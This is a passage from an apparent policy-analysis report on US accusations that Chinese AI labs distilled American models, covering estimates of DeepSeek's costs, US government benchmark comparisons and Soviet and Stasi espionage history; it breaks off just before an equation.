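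The agencies were more specific about methods and models than about quantities. The totals in billions and millions cover all six companies together and could fit anything from a modest experiment to an enormous campaign. The agencies did not quantify how much government officials knew, or the "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs that they attributed to distillation. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, but they gave no corrected figure.

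### Sources that came out after the copy

The agencies' dates for DeepSeek don't fit together. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it distilled 12 American models to train V3 and R1. V3, its general-purpose model, first came out in December 2024, and R1, its reasoning model, followed in January 2025. Most of the 12 didn't exist yet. DeepSeek did release new versions of both models later, which may be what the agencies meant:

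| Models on the agencies' list | Released | First DeepSeek version released afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Revised V3, March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Revised R1, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
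| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Later versions explain part of the list, though six days or two weeks would leave very little time to collect data and train on it. They don't explain the last two rows, because August and September aren't "mid-2025". The agencies may have merged records from several periods under one heading or got the closing date wrong.

The list therefore can't account for the original R1, whose low reported cost had shaken the American stock market, though this doesn't undermine the claim that DeepSeek copied American models. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini", which is not an official name, came out early enough to help train R1. The list also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 was most often compared with, even though OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning.

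The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes GPT-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI gives away. The licence lets anyone build on the model, so training on its outputs would hardly be theft.

### Did the companies depend on it?

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can put a lot of effort into something that contributes only part of the result, and the agencies didn't compare distillation with the companies' other work.

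The amounts of data suggest that distillation mattered more to some companies than to others. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have got 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. The supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 used about 20 billion, so he thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference. For comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. But Anthropic could count only the Claude traffic it noticed, and DeepSeek may have collected far more from other companies' models.

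*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (beren, 2026) makes another objection, that copied answers mainly give a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that now produces the largest gains. In this stage, a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes and failures. Answers copied from another model are a poor substitute because they don't show where the model's own attempts go wrong. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a model could learn to reason without first training on copied answers. The blogger works at Zyphra, an American AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has practical experience of the method and a reason to defend it.

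DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two ways of training the same mid-sized model. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47 per cent on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, while training on R1's answers brought it to 73 per cent. This suggests that a small developer with access to a much stronger model gains more from copying its answers than from reinforcement learning alone. The result doesn't show that copying could have produced R1, since the stronger model had to be trained first.

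The agencies also wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Before the advisory, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 had probably come too late to matter. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, dates Fable 5's launch to 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3's. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that restrictions on Fable 5 took effect only three days after its launch.

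Three days may have been enough to collect the data. At the rate of the Alibaba campaign, Moonshot could have made 1.9 million exchanges in that time. At 10,000 tokens each, they would total about 19 billion tokens, nearly as much as Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. Moonshot would then have had about five weeks to clean the data, train on it and test the result. That could be enough for a late adjustment to an almost finished model, but probably not for the core of its development, because fine-tuning on copied answers normally comes before months of further work.

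The companies' use of computing power also counts against the agencies' claim. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Companies that mostly copied would need to experiment less.

A better test would be to cut off the companies' access and see how much they slow down. Something like this began in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic introduced new defences, including a limit on customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). By late November, Z.AI's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026).

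The United States was restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres at the same time, which complicates the test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That forecast is about computing power, and nobody has published a similar one for distillation alone.

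The public evidence indicates that distillation was probably an important source of training data for MiniMax, Moonshot and perhaps Alibaba, which is a weaker claim than the agencies made. The numbers published so far for DeepSeek are too small to show even that, although the agencies may have better data.

### Theft, or a broken contract?

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba didn't immediately respond when reporters asked about the accusations. DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained V3 on material collected from the web and hadn't intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The web is full of text written by chatbots, so accidentally collected text could account for some traces of GPT in V3, but not for thousands of coordinated questions to Claude.

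China's commerce ministry replied within a day of the advisory. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it said the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" and called distillation a common practice that American companies also use. It accused Washington of defending a monopoly and promised countermeasures against any sanctions. The ministry made a similar statement in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of copying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed a tension in that statement between the ministry's denial that Chinese companies distilled American models and its argument that everybody does it.

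The charge of double standards is partly fair. American laboratories trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western developers as dependent on Chinese models. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of those models for others to use, so an American doesn't need a false account to train on them.

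Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers outside the accused companies saw no evidence for the July accusation and pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. The investor Kevin Xu visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and found no national plan behind distillation. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he described it as a shortcut for independent companies that lack good data. He argued that laboratories inside large technology groups could use data from their sister companies, and that Anthropic hadn't caught any of them distilling. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, one of these groups, weakens that distinction, though a large group could still need the shortcut less.

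Xu considers the practice a breach of Anthropic's terms of service, which the company has the right to enforce, much as a restaurant may refuse a customer. Lambert notes that such terms have long banned using outputs to build competing models, and that AI companies took no action against the smaller developers who ignored them.

American law does not rule out this view. Economic espionage requires a trade secret, and an answer that a company sells to any customer is hard to call secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions, but acknowledges that whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets is a novel question. It considers the law against unauthorised computer access a more direct fit, because the companies used fraudulent accounts. Export controls don't cover the practice, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

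A campaign that uses thousands of false identities to evade a ban is more serious than "breach of terms" suggests. Extracting reasoning that the owner deliberately hides is also closer to taking a secret than saving ordinary answers is. But calling the campaign state espionage requires evidence that a government directed the companies or collected the results, and a government's "likely awareness" does not establish either.

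### Pricing the shortcut

Avoided cost is a good way to value research copied through distillation. It is what the copier would have spent to reach the same ability without copying, minus what it spends on distillation. That spending includes access to the teacher model, preparing the data and making up for any ability lost in copying. The months saved need a separate count, because a developer can't always speed up its work by spending more.

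Access is cheap. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1.5 million at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. The American agencies say the companies paid less by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

Preparing the data is harder. Lambert says that finding good questions is now often the most difficult part, and that answers from a strong teacher model sometimes make the student model worse. A weaker model is sometimes a better teacher than the best one.

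Published experiments give some idea of how much ability gets lost. Epoch AI compared R1 with four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on its answers. "Size" here means the number of weights a model uses at a time, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Size | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
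| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 on both tests, while the smallest scored little more than a third as high on AIME and just under half as high on GPQA. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, so an outsider might do worse. Two tests are also weak evidence of general ability, because copied models often do relatively well on the tests their developers aimed at and badly on tasks that need broad knowledge.

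Epoch AI calls this and other evidence patchy, but guesses from it that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold across a broad range of abilities. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so copying could make up for part of that difference, but probably not all of it.

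In a hypothetical example, a developer could build a model without copying for $100 million. With copying, it spends $40 million on experiments and training, $1.5 million on access and $8.5 million on preparing the data. The copy falls short of the target, so the developer spends another $15 million on reinforcement learning. The total is $65 million, so copying saves $35 million.

That estimate of the saving is too high if the developer had a cheaper alternative than building everything itself. American laboratories pay specialists to write out solutions to difficult problems, and Chinese laboratories could do the same. If the developer could have bought such data for $35 million and spent the same $40 million on training, it would have spent $75 million without copying, so distillation saved it only $10 million. This alternative is realistic only if good data is available. The Zyphra blogger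 thinks China has plenty of suitable experts, but one team told Xu that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found their work poor. Xu expects a better market to develop if American companies block distillation, in which case the saving would shrink over time.

The months saved by copying are harder to estimate. Copying can't begin until the teacher model is on sale, and a new training run may take another three months, so a company that only copies will always be behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Copying saved three months if the gap would have been ten months without distillation, but only about two weeks if it would have been seven and a half. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the gap without distillation, and Lambert doubts that distillation's effect would be easy to measure in months.

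## How outsiders estimated DeepSeek's programme

To judge how much stolen or copied research helps a laboratory, outsiders must estimate from public evidence what the laboratory could do without it. Figures for DeepSeek's spending range from $5.6 million to about $1.6 billion, even though it releases its weights and publishes detailed papers, which should make it one of the easier cases.

### What each cost figure counts

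In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model from which it later built R1, at $5.576 million. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek assumed would rent for $2 an hour each. The company said the figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news stories a month later left that out.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared this to quoting one item on a parts list as the cost of the whole product. They work at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. (Its founder, Dylan Patel, isn't the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.) They estimated what DeepSeek had spent on hardware:

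| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million (DeepSeek) | Chip rent for V3's official training | Earlier experiments, salaries, data |
| Over $500 million (Patel and colleagues) | A minimum for AI hardware over the company's history | Running costs, salaries, data |
| About $1.6 billion (Patel and colleagues) | All the servers | Running costs, salaries, data |
| $944 million (Patel and colleagues) | Running those servers | Buying them, salaries, data |

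The larger figures are much less certain than the first. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created DeepSeek, uses the same chips for trading, so not all of the $1.6 billion went to AI research. OODA Loop, a news site, cites the same analysis but gives the cost of the servers as about $1.3 billion. The two versions differ by about $300 million, which is more than 50 times the published cost of training V3.

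The NSA, CISA and FBI object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omits the cost of allegedly distilled data. This doesn't support SemiAnalysis's estimate, because the figure would leave out the research and the servers even if DeepSeek had copied nothing.

These figures could all be right. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, enough for 438 million chip-hours a year. V3's official training took 0.6 per cent of that. Outsiders don't know how the company and its owner divided the rest among experiments, other models, customers and trading.

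Repeating the training would have cost about $5.6 million for a company that already had DeepSeek's code, data and chips. A company starting from nothing would also have had to pay for the failed experiments, which are the main expense that a thief of research avoids. None of the figures gives the cost of those experiments separately.

### Chips, papers, staff and weights

Customs records and Nvidia's sales figures can show roughly how many chips went to a country, but rarely who ended up with them. A buyer can conceal its identity by using a middleman, or rent chips in a foreign data centre, which Chinese import records won't show. High-Flyer bought 10,000 chips in 2021, before the American export restrictions, so an analyst who looked only at later shipments would miss them.

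The type of chip also matters. Some commentators took SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips to be H100s, which were among Nvidia's best. Patel and colleagues counted only about 10,000 H100s, plus 10,000 H800s, which compute equally fast. If the other 30,000 were H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules, each did only about 15 per cent as many calculations per second as an H100. All 50,000 chips together would then have matched about 24,500 H100s, about half of what those commentators assumed.

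Even a correct count is a poor guide to the quality of the models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 100 times as much compute to train as V3. But an updated V3, released a month after Grok 3, scored 137 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 139 for Grok 3, a difference within the margin of error.

Published papers describe techniques that outsiders can't infer from a chip count. In 2024 DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, which cuts by about 93 per cent the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation, and so makes the model cheaper to run. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing it. But a laboratory can publish its older methods and keep the best ones secret, or leave out awkward numbers. DeepSeek's first R1 paper didn't mention the compute used, and Patel and colleagues suspected that the company wanted to conceal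 how many chips it had. A revised version in *Nature* in September 2025 gave $294,000 as the cost of turning V3 into R1, which again covered only the training.

Counting papers is less useful than reading them. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that China produced 41 per cent of top papers, but the United States had 50 notable models to China's 30.

Job advertisements can reveal a project before it produces results. DeepSeek promised applicants unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips, which supports the higher hardware estimates, although companies have an incentive to exaggerate when recruiting. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025. At an assumed average of $200,000 each, a year's pay would have been $30 million, more than five times the published cost of training V3. The headcount may understate the team's size, because DeepSeek shared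 staff with High-Flyer, which may have employed some of the team.

Patents show what a company wants to protect and who invented it, but patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, an 18-month-old method needs nearly five times as much compute as a current one. A company that prefers secrecy won't apply, and one that wants to mislead rivals can patent ideas it has abandoned.

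The released weights allow a better check on DeepSeek's claim. Anyone who downloads V3 can see that it uses 37 billion weights for each token. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, and DeepSeek said it had used 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute is almost the same. To finish the training in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips had to run at about a third of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run. The $5.6 million figure is therefore believable for what it covers. But the token count was reported by DeepSeek itself, and finished weights contain no record of failed experiments. A company that wants to look weaker than it is can also release a lesser model and keep a better one.

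### The US government's tests

Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks, measure what a finished model can do, regardless of what it cost to build. A developer can look better than it is by reporting only favourable benchmarks or by training its model on the test questions. Copying another model's answers also raises scores without showing that the developer's own research is good. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying.

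The American government also tests Chinese frontier models itself. The president's AI plan assigns this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST calls the centre a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, so CAISI is not neutral, but it publishes its methods.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, which it had chosen before seeing the results. It ran the weights on rented chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it had set the model up properly. These are six of the nine results:

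| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
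| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 came close to the American models on the well-known public benchmarks but did much worse on the two private ones. This is what one would expect if DeepSeek had trained V4 with the public benchmarks in mind. But the best models already score nearly 100 per cent on some of those benchmarks, which leaves little room for a gap to show.

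CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

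CAISI concluded that V4 was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's result also depends on its choice to weight the five fields equally, which made a single hacking benchmark count for a fifth of V4's score. CAISI had run V4 on only some of that benchmark's tasks.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026, but only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. One benchmark measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study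 shows*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none.

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

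The testers called these results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores measure what American companies possess rather than what their customers can use. The gap could have been large in July and still have been shrinking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported a separate British finding that open-weight models had come closer to the hacking ability of the best closed models during the year.

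### How many months behind?

Epoch AI, which is independent of both governments, estimated an average gap of seven months, with individual gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Its average is close to CAISI's result, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both organisations use versions of item response theory and many of the same kinds of test. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, gave a range of 3 to 12 months, according to a translation on Huxiu.

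Estimates of how far behind a model is can depend on the index used. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Kimi K3 did well on short coding problems and tasks where a model acts as an agent, which together made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. Epoch AI's index includes very difficult mathematics, on which Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old American model.

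In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, which was Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis also replaced some of the tasks, so private questions may not account for the whole change. But the models had not got worse, and anyone who relied on the old index would have thought China was much closer.

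Earlier that month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such a percentage is hard to convert into time. V4 was only three points behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, yet CAISI put it eight months behind overall.

These estimates all compare models that outsiders can test, so they leave out the time a company keeps a model private. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If the public gap is seven months, and the American leader keeps its models private for three months and the Chinese leader for one, the real gap is nine months. If those delays are reversed, the real gap is five months.

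Outsiders can seldom find out how long a company waits before releasing a model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) appeared alongside news of a document, attributed to DeepSeek, that sets three tiers for releasing models based on how they compare with the best open-weight and frontier systems. If the document is genuine, DeepSeek's public models may become a worse guide to its private ones.

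### Reasons to steal on both sides

Stealing a finished model saves a follower at most the time it would have needed to match that model on its own. This lead time can differ from the usual estimates of the gap, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

In July 2026 the blogger scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027. A Chinese laboratory that stole the model when Anthropic announced it in April 2026 would therefore have gained 11 months at most. If it had stolen the model when Kimi K3 came out in July, it would have gained less than eight months. The projection assumes that Chinese progress continues at the same rate, and scaling01 gives a range of about 9 to 14 months for the 11-month figure.

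This limit doesn't apply to algorithmic insights in the same way. Two laboratories with equally good models may have solved different problems, so each could still learn a lot from the other's research. A follower with enough compute could even overtake the leader by combining the leader's methods with its own.

A leading laboratory can have reason to spy on one that is behind it. Chinese laboratories with few chips have had to learn to use them well. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. A method that saves compute is worth more to a company that buys more of it. A method that cuts compute costs by 10 per cent saves $10 million for a laboratory that spends $100 million on compute, and $100 million for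 an American rival that spends $1 billion.

DeepSeek published its best-known methods, so American companies haven't needed spies to get them. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy any published improvement almost immediately, and those laboratories were already interested in multi-head latent attention. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, its rivals would have to rediscover its new methods, hire people who knew them or steal them.

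Governments also have reason to spy on a rival laboratory to learn how good its unreleased models are, which no public benchmark can measure. The laboratory's internal test results would show this, though they would be of little use for building a model.

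## What the Soviet bomb and East German industry gained from spying

Governments that steal research seldom reveal how they used it, but two Cold War cases are better documented. Russia has published many papers from the Soviet atomic bomb project, including its chief scientist's comments on the stolen documents, and historians have used them to estimate how much time the spying saved. Germany preserved a database in which the Stasi, the East German security ministry, recorded what its informants sent home. Economists have estimated from it how much the spying raised the productivity of East German industry.

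### What Kurchatov learned from the stolen papers

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret report in which British physicists concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. According to *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, Soviet officials had until then assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. But the Soviet government did nothing with the report for almost a year. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought his British agents' information was suspiciously good.

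Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. In March 1943 Kurchatov wrote that the British material was immensely important because it would let Soviet physicists skip several laborious stages of research. Soviet physicists had thought centrifuges were the best way to enrich uranium, but the British preferred to force uranium gas through fine barriers, so Kurchatov added that method to the programme. He considered whether the British material might be a deception and judged it genuine.

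Later that month he wrote about plutonium, which a reactor can make from ordinary uranium. A plutonium bomb would avoid the problem of enrichment, and he asked the intelligence services to find out what American laboratories knew about it. By mid-1943 he was stressing the great value of 237 stolen documents on plutonium and enriched uranium.

Kurchatov's assessments are good evidence that the stolen papers influenced Soviet research, because he named the decisions they changed. They are weaker evidence of the papers' value, because he needed the support of the officials he was writing to and had hardly begun to build anything. A February 1943 progress report, published by the Wilson Center, shows that one planned device for separating uranium existed only as a draft design.

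The most detailed information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist. In 1944 he joined Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory to which Aschenbrenner compares today's AI laboratories. Fuchs reported that plutonium from a reactor tends to split spontaneously, which ruled out the simplest bomb design. Soviet physicists could not have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to test. Fuchs also described the bomb that the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki.

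The first Soviet bomb used that design. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They also had reason to fear what Beria would do if the test failed. A design that had already worked was less likely to fail, which was valuable to them even if copying it saved no time.

Secrecy reduced the benefit of spying to the Soviet bomb project. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising approaches at meetings and let them do the research, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Soviet scientists therefore repeated work that the Americans had already done, though this also gave them experience and a check on the spies' information. Some learned only decades later that the ideas credited to Kurchatov's famous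 intuition had often come from stolen papers.

### What the spies could not supply

Kurchatov had much more information than he could use. His laboratory started with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). In July 1943 he told the government that the country needed to accumulate 100 tons of uranium in 1944 and 1945. By September 1944 he had received another 3,000 pages of foreign material, but he wrote to Beria that the Soviet work was still "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director, Soviet Nuclear Program, to Lavrenti Beria*). He complained especially about raw materials and uranium separation.

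In August 1945 the Soviet Union still didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Khariton and a colleague had searched defeated Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov reportedly said the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. From 1946 most Soviet uranium came from Eastern Europe, above all from large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

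Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project. About half were mining or looking for uranium, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. The plants also had serious problems. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

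For most of the war the project also lacked priority. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for the laboratory. After the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and according to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov could have anything he asked for. The bombing was public proof that the bomb worked, so Stalin did not need spies to tell him. Within days, the United States also published an official account of its project, and a Russian translation soon followed. Soviet scientists would therefore have learned some of the same information without the spies, though the account left out the bomb's design.

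### How much time did spying save?

Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, think intelligence shortened the Soviet bomb project by about a year. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs alone saved between six months and two years. In his 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway wrote that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, so his dates imply a saving of about two or three years.

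The people involved disagreed even more. In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers said the project's success was based on their information. Angry scientists published secret records to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said it had left many questions unanswered. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov, who is also sceptical, has suggested that spying may have saved time mainly by sparing Khariton dangerous experiments to find out how much plutonium a bomb needed.

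The shortage of uranium is another reason for doubt. Suppose a country needs four years to produce plutonium and three to design a bomb, and does both at once. The bomb will be ready after four years, even if a spy steals the design and cuts the second task to one year. If a spy instead helps the country produce plutonium in three years, the bomb will be ready a year sooner.

Fuchs's description of the bomb therefore saved time only if the Soviet designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready. They probably would have, since the Soviet Union didn't test a better bomb of its own design until September 1951, 25 months after it tested its copy of the American one. Its designers might have finished sooner if they hadn't been busy with the copy, but they also learned from it. Stolen information about reactors could also have saved time on the plutonium. A total saving of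 one to two years therefore seems reasonable, and three years seems high.

How much those years mattered depends on what happened in them. History Today's article calls the time Fuchs saved insignificant beside decades of nuclear confrontation. But the Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If the test had come two years later, Stalin would have had to decide whether to approve North Korea's invasion without a bomb of his own, though nobody can show that he would have decided differently.

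### Misjudging Germany and the Soviet Union

The United States built its bomb partly out of fear that Germany would have one first, but the German government had decided during the war not to try seriously. Germany seemed to have everything it needed, including some of the world's best physicists and, through its conquests, uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, more than 1,000 tons of uranium concentrate in Belgium and a heavy-water plant in Norway. Yet when the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Holloway has seen an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on the project.

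The Allies learned this from the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies to search for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they found a leading physicist's papers, which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In April 1945 they reached the last German reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch, and found that it had never sustained a chain reaction. The Allies could tell from Germany's physicists and materials what it might attempt, but they needed the project's own papers and equipment to see how little it had done.

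American officials then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union:

| Forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American project, 1945 | In about 20 years |
| Kurchatov's first plan | 1947 |
| CIA, 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| American intelligence, July 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |
| Actual test | August 1949 |

Groves expected the Soviet Union to be short of uranium because he believed the world had little and the United States controlled most of it. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, but Groves underestimated how much it would find by searching hard. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* notes that the forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 was made only weeks before the Soviet test. The United States discovered the test from radioactive dust collected by an aircraft. The detection system had raised 111 earlier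 alarms, all with natural causes.

Spying explains only part of the American error. If spying saved two years, the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb in August 1951 without it, almost two years before the date American intelligence thought most likely. Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, made the opposite error and expected the test about two years before it took place.

### The Stasi's database

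The Soviet bomb was a single project with a known finishing date, but East German spies collected information on computers, chemicals, machinery and many other products. Economists therefore had to look for the effect of the spying in the productivity of whole industries.

West Germany and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist countries. East Germany responded partly by recruiting engineers and other employees of Western companies as informants. The Stasi recorded the date, source and subject of almost everything these informants sent. State companies could also make requests. In November 1986, for example, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena ordered documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered several items in 1988.

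In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Glitz and Meyersson compared these records with the performance of East German industry. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), they matched 151,627 pieces of information to 16 industries. They did this using the keywords Stasi staff had attached to each item, so an item tagged "microelectronics" counted towards computers and electronics. That industry accounted for about two thirds of the matched items.

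Their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), measures the flow of secrets by the number of items the Stasi received about an industry over three years, divided by the industry's output in millions of euros. The average was about 1.5 items per million euros. The measure adjusts for the size of the industry but counts a trivial brochure the same as a complete chip design.

### From reports to productivity

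The outcome that Glitz and Meyersson studied was total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. An industry that makes more with the same workers and machines has become more productive. They asked whether the gap between West and East Germany narrowed after the Stasi had received unusually many secrets about an industry. Leaving out some further controls, their equation is:

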